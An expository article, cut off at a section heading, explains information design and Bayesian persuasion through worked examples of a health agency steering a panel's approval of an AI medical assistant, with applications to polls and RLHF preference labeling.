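# Information design and expressed preferences: how an elicitor's choice of information steers what a population says it wants

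## What it means to shape preferences by choosing information

Information design is a branch of economics that studies how one party can influence other people's choices by deciding what they learn beforehand. That party cannot pay people, threaten them or take options away, and in the standard theory it does not lie to them either. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the field and its applications, including school grades, bank stress tests and traffic routing. The same analysis applies when the choice is an answer to a question about what one wants, as in an opinion poll, a public consultation, or the comparison tasks companies use to collect human judgments for training AI systems. The elicitor is the party that asks the question, and the respondents are the people who answer it.

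### A panel on medical advice

Suppose a health agency (the elicitor) convenes a panel of citizens (the respondents) and asks whether an AI assistant should give medical advice. For simplicity, the assistant is either reliable or unreliable, and the panelists do not know which. This unknown fact is the state. Before seeing any evidence, the panelists put the probability of "reliable" at 40%, which is their prior. Each panelist wants the assistant to give advice if it is reliable and stay silent if it is not, and considers the two mistakes equally bad. Each therefore says yes if they put the probability of "reliable" at 50% or more.

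The agency can commission one of two tests and show the panel the result. The first consists of exam questions, which a reliable assistant passes 90% of the time and an unreliable one passes 50% of the time. The second consists of conversations with patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. A reliable assistant again passes 90% of the time, but an unreliable one passes only 10% of the time. The result that the panel sees, pass or fail, is the signal. The rule that fixes how likely each signal is in each state is the information structure, and this rule is what the agency chooses. The panelists know which test the agency picked, and they revise their prior by Bayes' rule. After a pass on the exam questions, the probability that the assistant is reliable becomes

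(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.36 / 0.66 ≈ 55%

This revised probability is called the posterior. The table gives the corresponding figures for each of the agency's choices and, for comparison, for no information and for full disclosure, under which the panel always learns the state.

| What the panel sees | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail | How often the panel says yes |
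|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (stays at 40%) | (stays at 40%) | 0% |
| Result on exam questions | 55% | 12% | 66% |
| Result on patient conversations | 86% | 7% | 42% |
| The state itself (full disclosure) | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The agency raises the approval rate from 40% to 66% by choosing the exam. All the figures it shows are true, and the panelists reason correctly from them. The increase comes from the 30 cases in 100 in which an unreliable assistant passes the easier test and the panelists approve it because an assistant that passes is more likely to be reliable than not.

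The order of events matters here. In the timing that Bergemann and Morris set out, the designer fixes the rule first, the state comes about afterwards, and only then do people receive their signals and act. Economists call this assumption commitment. Bergemann and Morris concede that it may be problematic in many settings and defend it as a benchmark. It does not require the designer to know the state: a doctor can order a diagnostic test of a given accuracy without knowing what the patient has, and the agency is in the same position. But an agency that runs both tests and then shows the panel only the more flattering result has departed from its rule, and panelists who still believe in the original rule will read too much into what they see. Commitment is easiest to defend where the rule is public. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school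 whose grading policy everyone knows. (The vocabulary varies: Kamenica uses "signal" for the whole rule and "signal realization" for the particular message.)

### Underlying and expressed preferences

A panelist's underlying preference is how she values each option in each state. For example, an assistant's advice is good for her if the assistant is reliable and bad if it is not. Her expressed preference is the answer she gives, which also depends on her beliefs and the question she is asked. Suppose she says yes after learning that the assistant passed the exam, but would have said no after learning that it failed on the patient conversations. Her underlying preference is the same in both cases. An agency that reports only that "the panel wants AI medical advice" therefore leaves out the information the panel was shown, which affected its answer.

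This distinction matters in AI because developers train systems on expressed preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic version, human annotators see two outputs that a language model has produced for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network that gives each output a numerical score, so that the gaps between scores match how often people picked one output over another, usually according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If 80 of 100 annotators pick answer A over answer B, for instance, the fit pushes A's score above B's by roughly the amount that predicts an 80% choice rate. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs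 with high scores. Developers who use this method assume that a true reward function exists and that people's choices reflect it, apart from noise. A basic comparison dataset records the prompt, the two outputs and the choice, but not what the annotators believed when they chose. If a shift in their beliefs changes their choices, the scores therefore change as though the quality of the outputs had changed.

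Researchers disagree about whether people always have a stable underlying preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, removing the annotators with highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators may still have settled views on some questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from no attitude at all to a genuine preference. The economic theory applies most directly to answers that reflect genuine preferences. When people have little or no prior attitude, an elicitor may be supplying the preference along with the information.

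### Three ways an answer can move

The panel case involves a change of belief, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example that shows how a similar change can occur in AI labeling. A car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A labeler who believes the trained car will drive flawlessly has reason to prefer the short road, while one who expects it to make mistakes has reason to prefer the long one. Both want the car to arrive quickly and undamaged, but they disagree about how well it will drive. An elicitor who shows them a video of the car driving well or badly can change that belief, and therefore which road they prefer.

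An answer can also change because respondents understand the question differently, even if their values stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare two paths of a vehicle across a grid, and varied only the wording: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These are different questions, though they all produce data of the same form. For example, someone who compares a lottery winner with a person who never bought a ticket can, without contradiction, favor the winner on outcomes and the abstainer on decision-making. In the panel case, some members might take "give medical advice" to mean replacing a doctor, and others might take it to mean answering at night when no doctor is available. An organizer who clarifies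 the phrase either way will change the number of people who say yes, without changing anyone's estimate of the assistant's reliability.

Finally, the values themselves may change. A panelist who listens to patients who cannot get an appointment, or who spends a weekend arguing with people who distrust the idea, may come to value access to care or privacy more. Deliberative polling is a similar case. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how organizers of such polls survey a representative group, let its members learn about an issue and discuss it, and then survey them again. Participants revise their opinions in response to both facts and arguments. The facts change beliefs, but the arguments may also change values, and comparing the two surveys shows only the combined effect.

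In the strict sense, information design covers only changes of belief. In the model Kamenica presents, the respondent's utility depends on her action and the state of the world, and this utility function stays fixed. She understands how the information was produced and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Results about how far an elicitor can move such a respondent do not carry over to wording effects or changes in values. A shift in people's answers also does not, by itself, show that information design caused it. When two groups answer differently, follow-up questions can in principle separate the explanations. Differences that come from beliefs should disappear once both groups learn and accept the same facts, and differences that come from interpretation should disappear once both groups understand the question the same way. A difference caused by a change in values would remain after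 both steps. In practice, a single intervention may change more than one of these. For example, a video of a car crashing changes estimates of the car's ability, but it may also lead viewers to read "Which do you prefer?" as a question about safety.

### What the elicitor is after

The information an elicitor should choose depends on its purpose. Earlier work in computer science assumed that the purpose was to learn. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014), for example, lists as natural goals finding the winning option, the group's whole ranking, or each person's complete preferences. An elicitor that also controls what respondents see can have other aims.

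The aim closest to this tradition is to learn what respondents would want if they were well informed. Organizers of deliberative polls pursue it openly, but Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the one that exists. For AI labeling, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers a representative sample of the current system's behavior, so that their beliefs about its abilities are accurate. Full disclosure seems to suit this aim, provided respondents can use what they learn. Dandekar and colleagues caution that information about a system's limitations may help only labelers with enough technical expertise to understand it.

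An elicitor may instead want answers that fit the assumptions of a learning algorithm. An algorithm that infers people's values from their choices needs a model of how values produce choices. It may assume that people compare the total reward within each of two video clips, or how good the decisions in each clip were. If people choose on a different basis, the algorithm will infer the wrong values even from sincere answers. Researchers have usually responded by looking for a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the model and changed the display, the respondents' training or the question so that the answers would match it, while trying to leave the respondents' reward function unchanged. Such steering can bring a trained system closer to what people value, which is a reason not to treat every attempt to influence annotators as manipulation. It also limits what the elicitor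 learns, since answers about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it but not whether buying the ticket was wise.

Other elicitors want a particular result. Much of the economic literature concerns such parties, such as a school that issues coarse grades to help its students get good jobs. If the health agency has already decided to deploy the assistant and wants the panel's approval, it will commission the exam questions. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstrations represent the system's actual behavior, so an elicitor who hides the failures is manipulating. An outsider can check this criterion against the material without guessing at motives. But it does not settle the panel case. The exam result accurately records how the assistant performs on exams, and whether it is representative depends on the use the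 panel has in mind. An elicitor can pursue a chosen outcome by selecting a lenient test and reporting the result truthfully and in full.

Outsiders often have little evidence of which of these aims an elicitor is pursuing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions that designers of RLHF pipelines must make, including whom to recruit, what instructions to give and how to combine conflicting judgments. Technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for these decisions, and sometimes give none.

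### Incentives and questions as alternative tools

An elicitor can also influence answers by means other than information, which economists study under separate names. The closest relative of information design is mechanism design. Kamenica explains that a mechanism designer takes what people know as given and chooses the rules of the game they play, while an information designer does the reverse. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) gives an example of mechanism design in a survey. A planner wants to learn which products a person finds acceptable and offers her a reward that depends on her answer. The planner designs the reward so that the truth is her best reply, without considering what she knows about the products. If the planner wants an unranked shortlist, then under some natural requirements only two requests work: her favorite product whenever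 at least one is acceptable, or the entire set of acceptable products.

The border between the two fields is partly a matter of convention, since Bergemann and Morris treat information design as the special case of mechanism design in which the designer has no control over outcomes. One party may also use both. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) analyzes a seller who sets a menu of qualities and prices and also decides how precisely buyers learn what the goods are worth to them, for example by offering a longer or shorter free trial. When the seller controls only information, full disclosure can be the most profitable policy. When it also controls the menu, it always gains by leaving some buyers with different values unable to tell which of those values is theirs. The result concerns sales revenue, so it does not transfer directly to surveys, but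 it suggests that an elicitor may choose information differently once it can attach rewards to answers.

Optimal question design aims instead to teach the elicitor as much as possible per question. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, consider a questionnaire about a long list of products. Respondents may skip a question that offers too many options, so the designer asks about a few at a time (which of products 1, 3 and 7 do you prefer?) and uses the answers so far to pick the next set. The best question maximizes the expected information gain (how much the designer's probabilities are expected to change) multiplied by the chance that respondents answer at all. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply a related idea to AI training, where human annotation is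 expensive and developers must decide which items to show people.

In these methods the elicitor updates on evidence, whereas in information design the respondent does. Fukuda and Inoue assume that the preferences they estimate stay constant during the survey, and they test their method only in simulations, where that assumption holds by construction. It may fail with human respondents, because the set of options offered can affect what people believe about those options or how they understand the question.

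## Theory: one respondent and one elicitor

The health agency in the panel example had to pick one of two ready-made tests. Suppose it can now commission a test with any pass rates it likes, and needs only one panelist's answer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such an elicitor can gain and which information structure it should choose. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation to persuade a judge to convict. Using the numbers from that example, the panelist has a prior of 30% that the assistant is reliable and says yes if her posterior is at least 50%. She knows which test the agency chose and that the agency wants a yes whether or not the assistant is reliable.

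### The best test

If the agency shows her nothing, she says no. If it always reveals the state, she says yes whenever the assistant is reliable, which is 30% of the time. The best test doubles that rate. It always passes a reliable assistant, and it passes an unreliable one with probability 3/7, or about 43%. By Bayes' rule, her posterior after a pass is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

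which is just enough for a yes. A reliable assistant never fails, so after a fail she is certain that the assistant is unreliable. Passes occur with probability 0.6, so she says yes 60% of the time. She does so although she knows that 70% of such assistants are unreliable and that the agency designed the test to win her approval.

The agency has no reason to fail a reliable assistant, because every such fail would lose it a yes and make a pass less convincing. It also gains nothing from convincing her more than necessary. If a pass raised her belief that the assistant is reliable to 60%, the agency could pass a few more unreliable assistants and still get its yes. The agency can get a yes 60% of the time only if she says yes when she is exactly indifferent. If she needs slightly more than 50%, the agency can pass unreliable assistants 40% of the time instead. Her posterior after a pass is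 then about 52%, and she says yes 58% of the time.

Rayo and Segal (2010) found a similar pattern a year earlier in *Optimal Information Disclosure*. Their sender has a stream of "prospects", each with some profit for the sender and some relevance to the receiver. The receiver accepts a prospect if its expected relevance exceeds what he gives up by accepting. The sender usually does best by giving the same signal for relevant but less profitable prospects ("baits") and for profitable but less relevant ones ("switches"). In the agency's case, the reliable assistants that pass serve as bait for the unreliable ones that also pass.

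### Bayes plausibility and the concave envelope

No test can make the panelist say yes with probability above 60%, because her posteriors must average to her prior of 30%. This follows from the law of total probability, with each posterior weighted by the probability of its signal. For the best test, the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it meets this condition. Let p be the probability that she says yes. Each yes requires a posterior of at least 50%, so the yes cases contribute at least 0.5p to the average. Since the average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6.

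Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that an elicitor can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors with some information structure. The probability of sending a signal in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that signal, multiplied by the overall probability of the signal and divided by the prior probability of the state. For example, the agency calculates how often an unreliable assistant should pass as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. It can therefore choose the posteriors first and then work out the test that produces them. It also never needs more signals than there are possible answers, because it can merge all the signals that lead to the same answer without changing what the respondent does.

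This turns the search for a test into a geometry problem. On a graph with the panelist's posterior on the horizontal axis and the agency's payoff on the vertical axis, the payoff is a single step, from 0 below a posterior of 0.5 to 1 at 0.5 and above. A test that leads to two posteriors corresponds to two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line between them. The agency wants the line that is highest at the prior. Here that line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

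If one repeats this for every possible prior, the highest attainable payoffs form the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original graph. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure and say that Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games used very similar methods.) The elicitor's highest attainable payoff is the height of the envelope at the prior, so the elicitor gains from providing information only if the envelope is above the original graph there. In the agency's case, the envelope is twice the prior up to a prior of 50% and stays at 100% after that. For the panel with a prior of 40%, the best test would therefore have produced 80% approval, compared with 66% for the exam questions.

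The approval threshold limits how much the elicitor can raise approval. If the prior is p and the threshold t is higher, the best approval rate is p/t, compared with p under full disclosure. With a prior of 30%, a respondent who says yes only when their belief reaches 90% gives the agency at most 33% approval.

### Full disclosure, partial disclosure or silence

The best policy depends on how the elicitor's payoff curves as the respondent's posterior changes. If the graph is convex, meaning that it bends upward, any line between two of its points lies above it. The elicitor then gains by spreading the posteriors as far apart as possible, which is full disclosure. An agency that wants only correct answers has a convex payoff. A panelist with posterior m answers correctly with probability m or 1 − m, whichever is larger. That probability is 70% at the prior and 100% when m is 0 or 1, so the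 agency should reveal everything.

If the graph is concave, spreading the posteriors lowers the average payoff, so silence is best. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with his estimate of the policy's value, but by less and less. If the two share a prior, no experiment raises his effort on average. Suppose the agency asks the panelist how much to spend on the assistant, and her answer, in millions, is the square root of her posterior. Silence yields √0.3, or about 0.55 million. Full disclosure yields 1 million in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.3 million.

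If the graph is a straight line, no information structure changes the average reply. An agency that asks the panelist to state her probability that the assistant is reliable, and cares only about the average reply, gets 30% whatever test it commissions. With a yes-or-no question, the agency can steer her toward a yes because her answer switches at a threshold instead of changing gradually with her belief.

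A step is neither convex nor concave, and the best policy is often partial disclosure. At a prior of 30%, bad news costs the agency nothing, because the panelist was going to say no anyway, while good news can win a yes. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this reasoning extends to almost any question with a limited set of answers, provided that there is some evidence the elicitor would want to share. (Respondents with different thresholds produce a graph with several steps.)

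An elicitor who disagrees with the respondent may reveal everything or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyze a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician sets a policy at the level she expects to be best for society. The lobbyist's favorite level is a weighted average of the socially best level and a fixed extreme. If the weight on the socially best level is above one half, the lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study, and if it is below one half, no study. This choice does not depend on how extreme the fixed level is, because the lobbyist suffers the resulting loss whatever the study finds.

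Applying the curvature test requires first calculating how the elicitor's payoff varies with the respondent's belief. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for full disclosure to be optimal that is stated directly in terms of the two parties' utility functions and is weaker than earlier conditions.

### What commitment buys

Suppose the agency runs the best test in private and then tells the panelist the result. If the assistant fails, the agency would rather report a pass. The panelist knows this, so she learns nothing from a reported pass. Her posterior stays at 30% and she says no every time. With commitment, the agency cannot lie in the 40% of cases in which the assistant fails, but it gets a yes in the other 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an elicitor with commitment does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication with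 the same rational respondent. The best value with commitment is therefore an upper bound for elicitors who cannot commit.

The agency has little temptation to gather more evidence than it planned. After a pass the panelist is already saying yes, and a second test could only change her mind. After a fail she is certain, so more evidence would not change her answer. The agency is tempted to misreport, however, and some institutions guard against that. The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. But *Brady* applies only to evidence that exists. Prosecutors still have wide control over which evidence they collect, and in the theory the gain comes from this choice.

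### Withholding true facts

Many elicitors cannot commit, but they also cannot easily lie, because a false statement would be illegal or easy to expose. They can still withhold true facts. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models this case with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns a larger commission the more the buyer orders. He may conceal any of the data but may not misreport it. This paper and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) are the standard sources for the result economists call unraveling.

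Suppose that the assistant has a safety score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that the agency knows the score and can prove it. The agency asks the panelist how many hours a day the assistant should be on duty, and it wants a high number. Her answer rises with the score she expects. If she took silence to mean an average score of 3, an agency with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing its score. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so an agency with a 3 would show it too. That would leave only 1 and 2, and an agency with a 2 would also disclose. Only an agency with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, and the panelist can work that out. She therefore assumes that a silent agency has a 1, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the agency's best reply is full disclosure.

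In the yes-or-no example, an agency that knows the state and can only withhold it therefore gets 30% approval, half of what it gets with commitment. It would do better if it knew only the result of a test. Suppose the agency publicly chooses the test with the 3/7 pass rate, sees the result in private, and can hide the result but not fake it. The panelist would infer a fail from silence, so the agency gains nothing by hiding one, and approval is again 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, outcomes in this setup match those under commitment. Kamenica doubts that this equivalence matters much in practice, since most real institutions more closely resemble the version with full commitment. Still, it shows that an elicitor can steer answers without being able to commit to its reports, as long as respondents know what it set out to learn.

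Milgrom states two conditions for unraveling: communication must be costless, and the decision maker must be able to detect that someone is withholding information. If the elicitor may have no evidence at all, respondents cannot tell an empty file from a hidden one. Suppose that a more optimistic panelist has a prior of 60% and that agencies know the state only one time in four. An agency that knows the assistant is unreliable stays silent, as does one that knows nothing. After silence her posterior is

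(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

and she still says yes. She approves in every case, whereas she would approve in only 90% of cases if agencies disclosed everything they knew. She makes no error of reasoning here. Silence is weak evidence because it often has an innocent explanation.

### Respondents who ignore selection

Unraveling also fails if respondents do not consider why they are seeing these facts and not others. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, define two extremes: a sophisticated agent, who updates on both the facts shown and the rule that selected them, and a naive agent, who updates on the facts as though their selection had nothing to do with their content. Real people may fall anywhere between the two, and researchers usually run laboratory experiments to find out where.

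The difference can be large. Suppose a reliable assistant passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unreliable one passes it 30% of the time. One pass raises the panelist's belief that the assistant is reliable from 30% to about 56%. The agency runs the test five times, with independent results, and shows her a single pass if there is one. A reliable assistant almost always passes at least once, and an unreliable one does so 83% of the time. A naive panelist therefore says yes in about 88% of cases, well above the 60% that no honest design can exceed with a rational respondent. The ceiling does not apply because her posteriors average about 53% rather than her prior of 30%, so they are not Bayes plausible.

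A sophisticated panelist who knows the agency ran the test five times assumes the other four results were fails, because the agency would have shown any other passes. She says no, even though she sees the same true result as the naive panelist. Running the test more often makes the naive panelist almost certain to approve, but it makes a single pass even less convincing to the sophisticated one.

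Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often favor the industry more than independent studies do, which fits this account. In their lobbying example, however, a lobbyist facing a rational politician would pay for a fully revealing study or for none. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example. The pattern alone does not show which explanation is right.

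In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) show that when firms and campaigners use data about a person's preferences to choose what to tell her, both sides can benefit. The outcome depends on how much the senders compete, whether firms can also personalize prices, and whether people are wary of the data collection.

### Choosing which features to highlight

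An elicitor often has far more true information than a respondent can read. Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case, such as a job application or a medical file, and shows a person only a few of them. They assume the designer and the person share a goal, so the only problem is how the person will interpret the selection.

Even then, a policy that is ideal for sophisticated people can badly mislead naive ones. In one of their examples, a case has a small feature worth 0 or 1 and a large feature worth 0 or some odd number, say 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one feature. It shows the small feature if the two add up to an odd number and the large feature otherwise. A sophisticated person can always work out the hidden value. If she sees a small feature of 0, for example, she knows the sum is odd, so the large feature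 must be 9. A naive person doesn't make this inference and guesses the average for whatever is hidden. Her mean squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed her the large feature.

Another of their examples shows that learning one more fact can make a naive person's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a product is equally likely to have fault A, fault B or neither, and in fact has neither. If the algorithm truthfully reports that fault A is absent, a naive person raises her probability of fault B from 1/3 to 1/2. Her total squared error over the two faults rises from 2/9 to 1/4. A sophisticated person could infer from the same report that the product has neither fault, if the algorithm's rule is to report any fault that exists.

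Guo and Spiess also simulated a naive buyer with data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The buyer tried to estimate each home's market value and other characteristics, and the algorithm could reveal anything except the value. The errors below are scaled so that showing the buyer nothing gives an error of 1.

| What the algorithm shows | Naive buyer's error |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.39 |
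| Ten features chosen separately for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 features | 0.24 |
| As many features as help, chosen for each home (median 25) | 0.13 |

Showing fewer features beat showing all of them because the algorithm knew each home's true value. It could pick facts that moved the buyer's estimate toward that value and leave out true facts that would have moved it away. The search doesn't require the target to be the true value, so an elicitor could also use it to find the true facts that move a naive respondent closest to the answer the elicitor prefers. Guo and Spiess mostly leave conflicts between the two parties' goals to future work, but they note that deception would then come mainly from leaving out the most relevant features, since the values shown remain correct.

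Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. If only a few features can be shown, a computer can find the best selection for a naive reader by trying every combination. For sophisticated readers the problem is NP-hard even when the algorithm can show only one feature, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Taking account of the selection can also make sophisticated readers less accurate if their picture of the world is slightly wrong. When Guo and Spiess drew simulated homes from the buyer's own statistical model and showed three features, taking account of the selection cut the error from 0.28 to 0.11. On the real homes it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.26, which they attribute to the model's imperfect fit.

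### Whether the respondent can lose

Defenders of information design can point out that a rational respondent is never worse off, on average, for receiving a signal. She could always ignore it and answer as she would have anyway, so she changes her answer only if she expects to do at least as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality is probably involved.

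This guarantees little, as the running example shows. An answer is right if the panelist says yes to a reliable assistant or no to an unreliable one.

| What the panelist sees | Says yes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 70% |
| The best test for the agency | 60% | 70% |
| The state itself | 30% | 100% |
| One pass picked from five attempts (naive panelist) | 88% | 42% |

The agency's best test leaves the panelist no better off than silence does, because the agency adds unreliable assistants to the passing group until a yes is worth exactly as much to her as a no. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in their example of a firm that designs a product trial, where the firm captures all of the consumer's gain. The argument therefore defends an elicitor only when its sole alternative was to provide nothing. If the elicitor could have revealed the state, the panelist would have been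 right every time.

The guarantee also depends on the respondent's prior being accurate. Suppose she believes 30% of such assistants are reliable when the true figure is 10%. She still says yes after every pass and is right in only 61% of cases, whereas she would have been right in 90% if she had always said no. If the agency knows the true figure and she does not, it can expect to benefit from her mistake. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2011) shows that more precise private information can also hurt a respondent, because it may make her easier for the elicitor to influence.

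Finally, the guarantee covers only the answer's value to the panelist. She is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 under both silence and the best test, but under silence she rejects 30 reliable assistants, while under the best test she approves 30 unreliable ones. She considers these mistakes equally bad, but the patients who go on to use the assistant may not, and the calculation doesn't include their interests.

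## Theory: a population whose members differ

Most elicitors question many people at once. Suppose the health agency faces a large panel whose members share the prior of 30% but want different amounts of assurance. One says yes if they think the assistant is more likely than not to be reliable, while another wants to be 90% sure. Let F(m) be the share of panelists whose approval threshold is m or lower. If all panelists see the same signal, which economists call a public signal, they reach the same posterior m, and a share F(m) of them says yes. With private signals, the agency can show different panelists different information.

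One example is F(m) = 3m² − 2m³, which puts half of the panelists' thresholds below 50% and about 16% above 75%. This distribution is invented, so the figures derived from it below are illustrative, not findings from a study.

### One test for everyone

If the agency shows the panel nothing, the posterior stays at 30% and the share saying yes is 3(0.09) − 2(0.027) = 21.6%. Under full disclosure, the whole panel approves a reliable assistant and rejects an unreliable one, so the average share saying yes is 30%.

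As with one respondent, the best test always passes a reliable assistant and sometimes passes an unreliable one. If a pass leads to a posterior of m, it occurs with probability 0.3/m, and the expected share of yes answers is

(0.3/m) × F(m) = 0.3 × (3m − 2m²)

which is largest where 3 − 4m = 0, at a posterior of 75%. The agency reaches that posterior by passing one unreliable assistant in seven. A pass then occurs 40% of the time and wins over 84.4% of the panel, for an average of 33.75%. No other public signal does better, because the line from the origin to the curve at m = 0.75 is part of the concave envelope of F.

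With a single panelist whose threshold is 50%, the agency could double the approval rate it would get under full disclosure. With this panel it gains less than four percentage points, because a lenient test does not convince the panelists with high thresholds and a strict one gives the others more assurance than they need. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(m) = m, no public signal would change the average share of panelists who approve.

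The curve in the example bends upward at first and downward later. Curello and Sinander (2024) point out in *The comparative statics of persuasion* that the cumulative distribution of any quantity whose density has a single peak has this S shape, and that much of the literature assumes it because the best policy is then simple. The best policy also depends on the panel's prior. If the prior were 80%, the agency would do best to disclose nothing, since 89.6% of the panel would say yes without any evidence, compared with an average of 80% under full disclosure.

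### A separate test for each panelist

Now suppose the agency knows each panelist's threshold and can show each of them the result of a different test. Panelists with a threshold t of 30% or less already say yes, so the agency shows them nothing. For each of the others it designs the test that would be best if she were the only respondent, and she says yes with probability 0.3/t. The density of thresholds is 6t(1 − t), so the total is

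21.6% + ∫ (0.3/t) × 6t(1 − t) dt = 21.6% + 44.1% = 65.7%

with the integral running from 0.3 to 1. Even rough knowledge helps. If the agency can tell only whether a panelist's threshold is above or below 50%, it can run one lenient test for the lower half and one strict test for the upper half.

| What the agency does | Average share saying yes |
|---|---|
| Shows nothing | 21.6% |
| Reveals the state | 30% |
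| Runs the best single test for everyone | 33.75% |
| Runs one test for each half of the panel | about 46% |
| Runs a separate test for each panelist | 65.7% |

The tailoring that produces this gain makes panelists' answers less accurate. Under the best single test, a panelist with a threshold of 50% gives the right answer 90% of the time, because the agency made the test strict enough for panelists who are harder to convince. A test tailored to her lowers that to 70%, the same as with no information.

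### Why asking people for their thresholds does not help

If an agency that does not know the thresholds asks for them and assigns each panelist the matching test, a panelist who understands the scheme will claim a very high threshold whatever her real one is. The tailored tests all pass a reliable assistant every time and differ only in how often they pass an unreliable one, and every panelist prefers the test that does so least often. If everyone claims a very high threshold, the agency ends up close to full disclosure and gets about 30%, less than it would from the best single test.

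An elicitor gains nothing by asking panelists for their thresholds and tailoring the information to their answers. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, compare two ways of informing someone whose type, such as her threshold, is private. In what they call an experiment, she receives the same information whatever her type. In a persuasion mechanism, she first reports her type, and her information depends on her report. They prove that an elicitor can do as well with some experiment as with any persuasion mechanism. So in the example, no scheme that relies on panelists' own reports can beat 33.75%.

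The proof depends on what a respondent can gain by misreporting. Suppose a panelist with threshold r gains 1 − r from approving a reliable assistant and loses r from approving an unreliable one. Each report gives her some overall chance q of saying yes, so her expected payoff from that report is a straight line in r with slope −q. She picks the report that is best for her, so her payoff as a function of r is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is a convex curve. This curve lies between her payoff from no information and her payoff from full disclosure. Kolotilin and colleagues show that for any convex curve between these bounds, there is an experiment that produces it. The slope of the curve also determines how often each type says yes, so the experiment gives the elicitor the same payoff as asking for reports.

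The theorem assumes that respondents choose between two answers, have utility that is linear in the state, have types that are independent of the state, and share the elicitor's prior about it. It also assumes that the elicitor cares about a weighted sum of the respondent's answer and her welfare, and cannot pay her. The independence condition would fail if, for example, panelists with low thresholds tended to be people who had used the assistant and seen it work. In a 2017 supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the equivalence always holds when there are only two states, but generally fails when respondents have more than two answers or their utility is not linear in the state. An elicitor who uses a five-point scale might therefore gain something by asking. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara 2024) extends the equivalence to people who must make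 an effort to take in the information.

Under these conditions, an elicitor can gain from tailoring information only by using knowledge that respondents did not supply strategically, such as records of their past behavior or answers they gave before they knew how anyone would use them.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply their result to a government that can ban media outlets. Each outlet endorses the government when the state of affairs is above the outlet's cutoff and criticizes it otherwise, so more hostile outlets have higher cutoffs. Readers decide whether to support the government. For many single-peaked distributions of readers, including the one above, the government does best to permit every outlet below some level of hostility and ban the rest. It would gain nothing by also forcing each reader to follow only one outlet. As a real parallel, they cite a list of the 20 most disloyal Russian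 outlets that a pro-Kremlin news site published in March 2014. A government adviser suggested closing the outlets in the order listed. In the model, the government censors less when the public becomes more skeptical of it, because it then needs stronger evidence to persuade the same people.

### When only the majority counts

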